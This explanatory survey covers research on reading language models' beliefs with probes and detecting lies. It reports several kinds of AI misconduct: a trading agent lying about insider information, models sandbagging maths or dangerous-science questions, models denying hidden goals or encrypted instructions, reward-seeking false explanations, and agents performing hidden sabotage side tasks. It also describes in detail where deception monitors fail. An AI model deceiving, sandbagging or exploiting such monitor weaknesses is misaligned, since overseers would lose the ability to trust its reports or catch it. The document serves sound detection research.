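They used 24 false facts of varying plausibility. The easiest concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others concerned earlier events or technical details, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The hardest contradicted basic knowledge, for example by claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers tried three ways of implanting a fact, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

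- They wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.
- They used AlphaEdit, a method that edits the parts of a model associated with individual facts.
- They wrote a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, had a language model produce documents set in that world, and trained the model on 40,000 of them mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

#### Does the model apply it?

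One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. If the model had only memorised a sentence about cakes, we would not expect the false fact to affect the last two answers.

Models given the prompt or trained on the documents usually applied the false fact, even several steps away from the original claim. A belief about gravity, for example, affected estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a fact without changing the others. Another language model judged all the answers, and the rates exclude those it labeled ambiguous.

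#### Does the model defend it?

The researchers challenged models that had been given a false fact through either a prompt or training on documents. They told each model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had it argue with Claude 4 Sonnet, which spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, though the most implausible facts were much less robust.

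The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, which made little difference. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. This shows that the belief was stable, though it could also mean that the model was not very good at checking its own reasoning.

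After training, the model in the gravity example used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Either kind of question alone would have given a misleading picture.

#### Does the model represent it as true?

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. They applied it to questions that offered both the implanted false answer and the original true one, and counted an implant as successful if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Both prompting and document training succeeded for most kinds of fact, but not for the most implausible ones.

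False facts held up much less well under challenge in prompted models than in trained ones, but the probe often gave the same reading for both. It seems to have detected what the model was treating as true in the current context, even if a challenge would change it. A researcher with only the probe would have confused a temporary assumption with a lasting belief.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained linear probes on 59 of the 60 facts and tested them on the remaining one. Including true implants made it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising synthetic training material.

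These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. But among those implanted with documents, they missed all the ones about events after the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events. The misses on later events are less surprising, because the model had no opposing knowledge and the researchers had chosen unexpected real events whose false versions often seemed more plausible even before training.

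If a probe can detect an implanted fact, that doesn't prove the model secretly disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe may have picked up traces of this style. Some features of one probe responded to hypothetical situations, and others to how normal something seemed. The model might register that a fact came from an odd source and still believe it, as a person can.

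In these experiments, a trained model's answers usually match the beliefs it has learned. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) studied the harder case of 13 reasoning models whose answers contradict their hidden beliefs. Cooney verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to other tasks. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A probe that works in one setting may therefore miss a belief in another, even when the experimenter has good evidence that the model holds it.

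### What counts as a belief?

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and the disagreement affects whether it makes sense to read a model's beliefs before its goals.

#### An inner representation

On the representational view, a belief is an inner state that carries information about the world and helps guide what the system does. This view gives the most support to reading beliefs first, because researchers can look for such a state while knowing little about the system's goals. But to confirm that the state guides action as a belief does, they need to know something about those goals.

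Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes are too coarse to establish whether a decoded direction is a belief. They distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer preparing a defence might accept that her client is innocent without being convinced. Her acceptance could guide her work, fit with her other assumptions and apply to many subjects, so it could meet much the same conditions as a belief.

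Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only the practical stakes change, while acceptance can vary with the stakes. If the lawyer had to bet her savings on her client's innocence, she might stop assuming it. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend starting with behaviour across many realistic settings and using internal tools alongside it. The distinction is a good reason to take probe readings under varied stakes and evidence, though not to stop using probes. The prompted facts in Slocum and colleagues' study look much like acceptance, which showed only when the facts were challenged.

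#### A pattern in conduct

According to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, we attribute beliefs to make sense of what someone does. We take Dennett's "intentional stance" when we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. No particular inner state has to correspond to each belief.

Davidson argued that we can't begin to interpret someone without assuming that their beliefs are mostly true and consistent. Someone learning an unknown language would start with sentences about rain or the chairs in the room rather than monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this "principle of charity" with their accuracy and coherence conditions, but they apply those conditions to inner representations.

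On this view, different pairs of beliefs and goals can explain the same choices, so researchers have to work out both together instead of treating decoded beliefs as fixed and inferring the goals from behaviour. A probe reading could still be a useful first guess. If it implied that a system wanted absurd things, an interpreter would have reason to revise the reading, not just the account of the system's goals.

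*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) shows that one can study belief this way without examining the network's internals. It treats a belief as a hidden quantity that any single answer may reflect only roughly, and estimates it from a model's responses to several prompts. The study covered screening for kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. It concludes that belief is a useful concept for predicting the behavior of highly capable models, at least in such settings. However, these tasks have fairly clear aims, so connecting beliefs with choices is easier than it would be for a system with unknown goals.

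#### No beliefs at all

Others deny that language models have beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" in 2021, arguing that they combine forms of language without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a basic language model only models which words are likely to follow others. In his view, it may contain knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, but it doesn't literally know anything.

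Levinstein and Herrmann reply that these arguments confuse what a system's training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and tracking the truth helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a network predict text, and whether it does is a question for experiments. Othello-GPT supports the general point, since training rewarded it only for predicting moves, yet it learned to represent the board and use that representation in its predictions.

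Interventions on truth directions are also evidence that something inside a language model is sensitive to truth. Someone who thinks belief requires an intention to communicate or direct contact with the world could accept this evidence and still say that a probe only reads stored information, much as an index helps a reader find an entry in an encyclopedia. On this view, the probe could still reveal a fact that the model's answers leave out, but calling that information a belief would not justify any further predictions about what the model will do.

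## What belief readings reveal about deception

In one test of deception, a language model acts as an automated trader. It receives an insider's tip about a coming merger, trades on it illegally and makes a profit. When its manager asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand, it usually says that it relied on market trends. If a probe showed that the model represented the tip as real while denying that it had known about the merger, that would support the claim that the model lied, but only under several assumptions. It would provide no direct evidence of the model's motive, such as avoiding getting caught.

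### From a contradiction to a lie

The inference is short. The model asserts a claim, its decoded belief contradicts the claim, and a lie is an assertion that the speaker believes false, so the model lied. This relies on four assumptions:

- The response makes a definite claim. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, give the example "Today is opposite day. The sky is not blue." The second sentence could mean that the sky is blue.
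- The probe works on this kind of text. A probe trained on short statements about cities may fail on an email to a manager.
- The decoded state is the model's own belief, and not common opinion or the view of a character.
- The model holds the belief while it is speaking. It may generally know a fact but lose track of it in the middle of a long calculation.

Researchers disagree about whether it is a lie or an error when a model that generally knows the truth says something false in a moment of confusion. Wang and colleagues count it as a lie. Cooney requires the model to know that it is lying in that context, because otherwise a detector would have no signal of lying to find.

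### Why the aim is a separate question

Deception also requires an aim to mislead. If someone writes "Respond incorrectly: What is the capital of France?" and the model answers "Toronto", it has said something it believes is false, but it probably doesn't expect or want anyone to believe it. A model that gave the same answer to make a student fail an exam would be deceiving the student. A perfect reading of the model's belief about France would be the same in both cases, because they differ in the model's goal, which is what it is trying to make the listener believe.

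In one experiment, Wang and colleagues asked Claude models multiple-choice questions, such as which tool best captures WiFi passwords, and added that the user wanted to steal a neighbour's password. The models often chose the wrong answer, although they chose the right one when the question was neutral. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers found an internal feature for "correct multiple-choice answer" that separated true from false answers perfectly in this setting. But they had also forced each response to begin with an open parenthesis, which stopped the models from refusing. Knowing that the model represented the correct answer therefore doesn't settle whether a wrong answer was an attempt to mislead a thief or just the closest thing to a refusal that was still possible.

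Decoding more beliefs would help somewhat. If a model represented the user as likely to believe its answer, that would be evidence that it wasn't just playing a harmless game. But expecting someone to be misled is different from wanting them to be. A company that publishes an accurate but technical safety notice may expect some readers to misunderstand it and wish they wouldn't.

### Lying, deceiving and being wrong

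The trading example can be varied to separate the three.

| What the trader says | Does it believe this? | Does it aim to mislead? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I didn't know about the merger", to hide the tip | No | Yes | A lie and a deception |
| "I looked at market trends", which is true, to hide the tip | Yes | Yes | A deception without a lie |
| "I didn't know about the merger", as a character in a story the user asked for | No | No | No deception, and a lie only on some definitions |
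| "I didn't know about the merger", after losing track of the tip | Yes | No | A sincere error |

A truth probe that worked perfectly would find a contradiction in the first and third cases and miss the deception in the second.

#### Misleading with the truth

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which used the trading test, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) asked the model to report on each illegal trade, including the information behind it. They labelled a report deceptive if it left out the insider information entirely. A report that mentions only "market analysis and trends" may contain no false sentence if the model also looked at those, so a truth probe could check every sentence and find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, a researcher would have to know which fact was missing, that the model knew it, and that the model left it out on purpose.

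Some detectors exclude such cases by design. In *Telling FIBS*, a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) aim to detect only "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes are false. They do not try to detect deceptive intent or misleading but true statements. Under their definition, a knowing falsehood can even be true. If a model wrongly believes that a file is empty and says that it contains data, its statement is true but still counts as a knowing falsehood.

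#### Role-play

Many tests of deception ask a model to play someone with a reason to lie. In one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' scenarios, a student invents a family emergency to explain a late assignment to a professor. The researchers rate these scenarios as low in realism, meaning that the model probably doesn't think the situation is real or that it is deceiving anyone. A detector that does well on these scenarios may have learned to recognise characters who lie, which could be useful but isn't the same as recognising that the model is deceiving its user.

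Role-play also makes it unclear whether the model is lying. Cooney notes that a role may cause a model to sincerely adopt a false belief for the rest of the conversation, in which case its answers aren't lies. Such a belief resembles the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted through prompts, which a truth probe classified as true even though the model gave them up when challenged.

#### Sincere error

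A reading of a model's belief should help distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, whereas fact-checking shows only that both are false. The reading should contradict a lie and agree with a mistake. If the probe tracks what is true instead of what the model believes, however, an honest mistake will look like a lie.

Separating lies from mistakes is also difficult for the people who build the tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues dropped one setting, an audit of an AI assistant at a company, because they couldn't tell whether the model's false answers were deceptive or confused. Cooney used another language model to check the labels in an existing dataset of wrong answers given under pressure. The checking model disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Some of those disagreements may be the checker's errors, but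 a perfect lie detector could still get a poor score on such a dataset.

### Two kinds of training contrast

A truth probe is trained on true and false statements, labelled by what each sentence says. Other probes are trained on examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, labelled by what the speaker did or was told to do. Both kinds go by names such as "lie detector" or "deception probe", although they can classify the same response differently.

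Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their main probe on behaviour. In each training pair, a user tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. The researchers inserted the same true sentence as the model's reply both times, for example "The blue whale is the largest animal on earth". They recorded activations on all but its last five tokens, so that the sentence could still have ended truthfully or falsely. A truth probe would have nothing to learn from such a pair, because the recorded part of the sentence is identical. Ideally, the difference between the activations represents an intention to finish the sentence deceptively.

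A probe trained on pairs in which only one half contains an instruction to be dishonest comes closer to reading an aim than a truth probe does. But the instruction itself is also a difference between the halves. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested whether this matters with replies that made no claim about the fact in question, so none could be a lie. Probes could still identify which instruction came before the reply. A high score on this kind of contrast can therefore mean that a probe has learned to detect the instruction.

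### Strategic deception in Llama

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether their probe worked in more realistic situations than the ones it was trained on. They fitted a linear probe to activations after layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A response's deception score is the average of the probe's scores for all its tokens. GPT-4o labelled most of the responses as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the main results leave out the ambiguous ones.

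| Test | What the model does | Honest responses | Deceptive responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Answers as a person with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Trading report | Reports an illegal trade to its manager | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Trading follow-up | Answers the manager's question about the tip | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | Follows an instruction to fail questions about dangerous science | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

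These are impressive results for a probe whose training data contained no actual deception. The follow-up result is less certain than the others because it rests on only 24 honest responses. The researchers also acknowledge that leaving out ambiguous responses may have removed the hardest cases.

They also set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of Llama's replies to ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. At that threshold, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. Cooney later tried to reproduce the result and found a problem in how the released code set the threshold. When Cooney corrected it, the share of deceptive role-play responses caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

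The original code pooled the scores of all tokens and took the 99th percentile, instead of first averaging the scores within each response. Pooling gives long responses more weight. Suppose 95 responses have 100 tokens each, all with a score of 0, and five one-token responses have a score of 3. The short responses supply only 5 of the 9,505 tokens, so the 99th percentile is 0. A threshold just above 0 flags all five short responses, which is 5% of responses instead of the intended 1%.

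With activations from two layers later, the alarm caught almost none of the deceptive responses in the two trading tests, although the probe could still separate them from honest ones reasonably well. The probe also gave honest responses to the test scenarios much higher scores than ordinary chat, and many of them were above the threshold. It seems to respond partly to situations that involve deception, even when the model is being honest.

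Individual errors support this explanation. In one role-play, an employee who had exaggerated their part in a project admitted it when the manager asked for details. The probe scored this honest confession higher than nearly all ordinary replies. In the late-assignment case, it detected the invented emergency but scored the apology around it as honest, so the average fell just below the threshold.

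Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that probes are promising for monitoring but that their current performance is "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". The deception in their tests was usually obvious from the full transcript, and the model often stated its intention in its written reasoning. The tests therefore can't show whether the probe would catch deception that a reader would miss.

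### When deception is rare

Even if the alarm did catch 95–99% of deceptive responses with 1% false positives, most of its alarms could be false. Let $\pi$ be the share of responses that are deceptive, $r$ the share of those that the alarm catches and $f$ its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are false is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{(1-\pi)\,f + \pi\, r}$$

Suppose 1,000 of a million responses are deceptive. The alarm flags between 950 and 990 of them, but also 9,990 of the other 999,000, so about 91% of the responses it flags are not deceptive. If it catches only 73.2% of deceptive responses, the corrected figure for role-play, that share rises to 93%.

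Catching more deceptive responses barely improves the share of alarms that are correct. Even if every deceptive response set off an alarm, 91% of alarms would be false, because honest responses are 999 times as common. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that the probe flags other responses as rarely as it flags ordinary chat. If 1% of those other responses involved money, secrets or past mistakes, and the probe flagged half of that 1%, it would raise about 4,900 more false alarms.

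Such an alarm can still help decide which responses to check. It narrows a million responses to about 11,000, of which roughly one in eleven is deceptive, compared with one in a thousand of the original million. A slower and more expensive method could then examine those 11,000. But the alarm would be a poor reason to shut down a model or conclude that a particular response was a lie.

### Lies trained into a model

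In most of these tests, the prompt included an instruction to deceive or put the model under pressure to do so. It would be more worrying if a model learned during training to hide something and did so without being told. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to lie.

#### Anthropic's dishonest models

Wang and colleagues compared many lie detection methods on Claude models in five settings. Two settings, including the questions about harmful plans, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 without extra training. The other three used models trained to conceal something. One did badly on maths problems unless a password was present. Another followed encrypted instructions but denied knowing about them. The third did things it expected to be rewarded for, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and gave other explanations when asked. The researchers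 let detectors learn from unrelated examples but not from labelled lies in the five settings, because nobody would have such labels for a model with unknown secrets.

The researchers got an average AUROC of 0.82 simply by quoting a transcript back to the same model and asking whether it contained false statements. The best method reached 0.88 by first training the model on examples of confessing to deception and using a prompt that encouraged honesty.

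Probes did worse. When the researchers repeated Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, with the most similar settings, the AUROC was 0.696, compared with 0.964 on Llama. Reading only the last token raised it to 0.816 at best. Probes also generalised poorly to the reward-seeking model's lies, and the researchers stopped working on the method. They caution that probes might have done better with more development. The feature for correct multiple-choice answers is some evidence for this, though it was specific to one kind of question.

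Simply asking the model worked because these lies were shallow. The researchers had trained the models to deny certain facts, but not to defend the denials when judging a transcript. A model that lied consistently in every context would defeat this method. The study gives some evidence that such consistency doesn't easily arise by default, but the researchers say they made little effort to produce it.

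#### Checking that the organism lies

A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may have changed that belief or taught the model the answer as a reflex. Cooney surveyed seven families of model organisms that other researchers had used and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The Llama model behind many of them was also unreliable about itself, saying that it had a hidden objective even without any special training. If a lie detector fails on an organism built from that model, the reason may be that the organism wasn't lying.

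Cooney's 13 organisms, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, were designed to avoid this problem. One type treats the user as a woman. It uses the feminine "allée" when translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. Another fails maths questions in English but answers normally in other languages. The gender organisms acted on their hidden belief in 60% to 78% of new situations where it was relevant, and on 94% of new questions the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

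The table compares detectors on ordinary prompted lies and on these organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. One detector is Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. Another, the "Did you lie?" probe, reads the model's activation at its yes-or-no answer to that question. The last detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions instead of activations.

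| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The last two columns differ because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. Cooney set the threshold on ordinary chat, and it was wrong for these models. The instruction probe kept some of the signal, but at that threshold it was almost useless for flagging deception.

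Training only partly explains the drop. In a further test, a Qwen model received the gender secret as an instruction, without training. The instruction probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.5 even then, so it doesn't work on this kind of denial. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 in the same test and got worse only after training, which can weaken the signal that a probe detects.

Prompted lies became easier to detect as models became more capable. Cooney tested four detectors, including a judge that reads the model's written reasoning, on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four did better on models that ranked higher on a general index of ability. The poor result on Claude Haiku 3.5 therefore probably doesn't mean that probes generally get worse as models improve. Nobody has shown that trained lies also become easier to detect in more capable models, because the model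 organisms came from only two closely related models.

Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The detectors may still be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model.

### A probe that reads obedience as truth

Sometimes a probe does worse than guessing on a deceptive model. Jayabahu describes a possible explanation other than the model hiding or erasing what it knows. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

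| Listener | Secret value | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the labels match both the secret value and the required answer. The probe can fit these labels perfectly by learning either one or a mixture, but if it learns the required answer, it will be wrong every time with rivals. ARC's diamond example describes the same problem, and Mallen and colleagues saw it in some of the probes on their quirky models.

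Jayabahu used rewards to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the game until it deceived rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value in conversations with rivals, meaning its ranking was almost exactly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still contained the information.

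With rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the secret value, so if the probe ranks a pair of cases correctly for one, it ranks them incorrectly for the other. The probe's AUROCs for the two must therefore add up to 1, so a score of 0.006 for the secret value means a score of 0.994 for the required answer.

This makes it less reliable to infer a lie when a model's answer contradicts its apparent belief. If the true value was 1 and the model said "0", the first probe would also decode "0". The answer and the apparent belief would agree, so the lie would look like a sincere error.

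Training on both kinds of conversation is a limited remedy because it requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which nobody has until its deception is discovered. The second probe also had about twice as much training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its improvement came from including rivals.

It is also unclear what the successful probe detected, because the prompt stated the secret value and the probe may have read a leftover copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. On one Gemma model told to deceive, the probe's accuracy was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect in later layers, which suggests that it was reading the result of a calculation. But none of the models deceived reliably in this version.

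When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the successful probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. The probe could easily decode the value, but the experiment gives little reason to think the model used that direction to choose its answer. Under the use condition discussed earlier, the probe's success is weaker evidence of a belief than its AUROC of 1.000 suggests.

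### Better results with more data and larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues report much better results on both sabotage and hidden goals. They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half with knowing falsehoods and half without. In most of the falsehoods, the model contradicts something earlier in the conversation, such as the result of a tool it just used. The text alone then shows whether the statement is a knowing falsehood, so the same data can train probes for many models.

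Most of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". The first answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive. The reply is false if it is "Yes" after a deceptive answer or "No" after an honest one. A probe can't do well using only the first answer or only the word in the reply, because whether the reply is false depends on both.

The researchers' largest probe is a small transformer. It reads six layers at every token of the last question and reply, whereas an ordinary linear probe reads one layer. To score a response, they ask a follow-up question, insert "Yes" as the reply in one version and "No" in the other, and take the difference between the probe's two scores. As with the contrast pairs in CCS, the subtraction cancels much of what the two versions share.

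#### Catching sabotage

In the sabotage tests, the researchers gave AI agents an ordinary computing task and sometimes a hidden side task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, they asked a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and used the probe to judge whether "No" would be a lie. The strongest probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976.

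This tests what the agent believes about its conduct rather than the conduct itself. A high score suggests that the agent believes it went beyond the user's request, which is useful to know even if its reasons are unclear. An agent that mistakenly thought the side task was part of the request should get a low score, even though it could do the same damage.

These agents were following instructions to carry out the side task, so the tests don't cover sabotage that a model chooses for itself. On the longer tasks, the researchers had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to avoid false alarms. An overseer who didn't know what to look for might do worse.

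#### One denial from two models

The most direct test of trained lies used two model organisms that gave the same denial of the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so only its denial was a lie. The researchers removed the written reasoning, which left no structural difference between the transcripts. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set on the same kind of data it was trained on, it caught 94% of the lies with 3% false positives.

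This is strong evidence that activations can contain information about a lie that is missing from the words. The probe was trained mostly on falsehoods that anyone could spot by reading the conversation, yet it worked on a secret about the model itself. But a probe that responded to how familiar each model was with a goal could also separate the two models, so such tests are most convincing when they include familiar goals that a model can honestly deny.

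#### Why the studies disagree

Cooney found that probes did poorly on models with hidden goals, while Hollinsworth and colleagues say theirs are highly effective in the same setting. The most likely explanation is that the probes differed. Cooney had suggested training detectors on more diverse examples and using more than one layer, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did both on a large scale. More varied data may not be enough on its own. When Cooney gave a single-layer probe a more varied training set, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

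Asking the model about its answer may also matter. The "Did you lie?" probe kept more of its accuracy on trained organisms than the probe that averaged over the original response, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used follow-up questions in all their agent tests. But Wang and colleagues added such a question before probing Claude Haiku 3.5 and saw no overall benefit, so follow-up questions can't be the whole explanation.

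The studies also emphasise different measures, balanced accuracy in one and AUROC in the other. That explains only part of the gap, because the best AUROC among Cooney's probes on trained lies was 0.75, far below 0.995.

So the earlier failures seem to come more from weak probes than from information missing in the models. But the newer study comes from a single team, and researchers gave its organisms their hidden goals. Cooney warns that lies that arise in other ways, at any stage of training, may look different inside a model. A detector's score on organisms may therefore not predict how well it would do on a model that learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

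### Detectors that read only text

Probes are worth using if they catch deception that a careful reader would miss, or if they do the same job with fewer resources. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did about as well as the probe when it read whole transcripts. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had also produced most of the labels treated as correct, though with more detailed instructions for each test. When it wrongly flagged ordinary chat as deceptive, Llama had usually made a factual mistake. A belief reading should be able to distinguish such sincere errors from lies.

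Text-based detectors do best when a model writes down its reasoning. A judge that read the reasoning of Cooney's organisms had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, far higher than the probes. The comparison favours the judge, since Cooney had kept only training examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. On prompted lies from four older models that don't write down their reasoning, the judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60, while the instruction probe scored between 0.74 and 0.84. A reader who sees only a wrong answer to a quiz question has little basis for telling a lie from a mistake.

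Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with monitors that weren't given the agent's reasoning or system prompt, because they expect written reasoning to become less reliable as evidence. The agent's activations can carry information from everything it has read, including the text withheld from the monitors, so the probes' small lead in accuracy matters less than their efficiency. The researchers estimate that the probes use orders of magnitude less compute than the monitors. A probe could therefore check every step an agent takes and pass suspicious ones to a monitor or a person.

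Asking a model several times is another option that takes few resources. Wang and colleagues found that when they sampled four answers with a prompt encouraging honesty, at least one was honest roughly as often as a single answer from a model they had trained to be honest. This works during an audit, where one confession gives investigators something to check. It's less useful for judging a particular answer, because investigators still have to decide which of the four to believe.

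Developers have already used internal readings to check deployed systems. Wang and colleagues say that probing and steering have been useful in alignment audits of leading models, although they got poor results with both themselves, and they suggest that honesty may be harder to probe than other properties. In an audit, a suspicious belief reading can show investigators where to start testing what the model is trying to achieve. They can use further questions and experiments to find out what the model gains from a false answer, whether it still gives that answer when the gain disappears, and whether it takes other steps to keep people from finding out.

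## Experiments that compare decoded beliefs with actions

If researchers can decode what a system takes to be true, they can work out which action would best serve a given goal and check whether the system chose it. The shortfall is the belief–action gap. To measure it, researchers decode the system's probability for each possible state of the world, find the action with the highest expected value, and subtract the expected value of the action the system took:

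$$\text{gap} = \max_{a'} \sum_s p(s)\,u(a',s) \;-\; \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the decoded probability of state $s$, $u$ is again the value of an action in a given state, and $a$ is the action taken. The gap is zero if no other action had a higher expected value under the decoded belief. Bad luck doesn't increase the gap, because it is calculated from expected values rather than outcomes.

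### A two-action game

In an invented game, a model and its opponent each choose A or B at the same time.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | Model 2, opponent 9 | Model 8, opponent 4 |
| Model plays B | Model 6, opponent 3 | Model 3, opponent 5 |

A probe decodes a probability of 0.7 that the opponent will play A. Given that probability, the model's expected payoff is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 points from A and 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 points from B. The model plays A. If its goal is to maximise its own points, the gap between its choice and the better action is 1.3 points.

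Suppose instead that the model wants to maximize the two players' combined points. The opponent can expect 7.5 points if the model plays A and 3.6 if it plays B, so the expected totals are 11.3 and 8.7, and the gap is zero. A is the best choice for any model that values an opponent's point at more than a third of its own. A is also best for a model that only wants to score at least 7 points, because B never gives it that many.

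As in the button example, a belief and a choice don't determine a goal, so the size of the gap depends on which goal the researcher assumes. It also depends on how accurately the probe reads the belief. For a model whose only goal is to score points for itself, A is the better choice whenever the opponent's probability of playing A is below 5/9, or about 0.56. If the model acts on a probability of 0.5 but the probe reads 0.7, the researcher will find a gap even when the model chooses A, the better choice given its actual belief.

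Researchers who don't know a model's goal can either state a goal in the prompt and assume the model adopts it, or infer the goal from the model's choices.

### Games with hidden information

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, stated the goal. In the matrix games, for example, the prompt said that all players wanted to maximise their points. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game:

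- Repeated matrix games like the one above, in which the model sees the payoffs and all past moves but not the probabilities with which its opponent chooses A or B.
- A version of Kuhn poker in which three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- The Chameleon, in which four players take turns to give a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and has to blend in.

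Linear probes decoded the hidden facts from activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose. The researchers also asked the model directly about the same facts to get its verbal beliefs.

#### Decoded and verbal beliefs

The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers on four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card, the chameleon's identity and the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone). Some of the model's answers were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common value. The model's answers were better on the fifth fact, the secret word, but the researchers had no trained probe for it and compared activations with the model's internal codes for the candidate words. The probes had the advantage of learning from up to 2,600 labelled games, while the model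 answered without practice.

Decoding got worse when the hidden fact took more steps to work out. In one test, the opponent was one of two types. If the types differed only in how often they played A, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. If each type also played differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the model had to derive each type's strategy from its payoffs, some probes' accuracy was close to chance.

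The decoded beliefs also responded less to evidence as a game went on. If one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, seeing A should multiply the odds of the first type by 0.28/0.63, or 0.44. In Llama, the decoded odds moved by about the right amount in early rounds and too little in later ones.

#### What the beliefs were worth

To measure the gap between decoded beliefs and actions, Sobotka and colleagues generated 1,000 matrix games with random payoffs between 0 and 10. They calculated the best response to the model's decoded belief about its opponent's strategy, and compared the expected payoff of that response with that of the model's own play. The best response did better in about 95% of games. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play, and acting on the decoded belief would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance.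 Best responses to the beliefs that models stated also did better than their actual play.

The 95% figure may overstate how uniform the failure is. The researchers compared a single best action with the model's full set of probabilities, so a model that gave the best action a 99% chance would still count as falling short. But their conclusion held when they used only the model's most likely action, so this comparison doesn't fully explain the gap.

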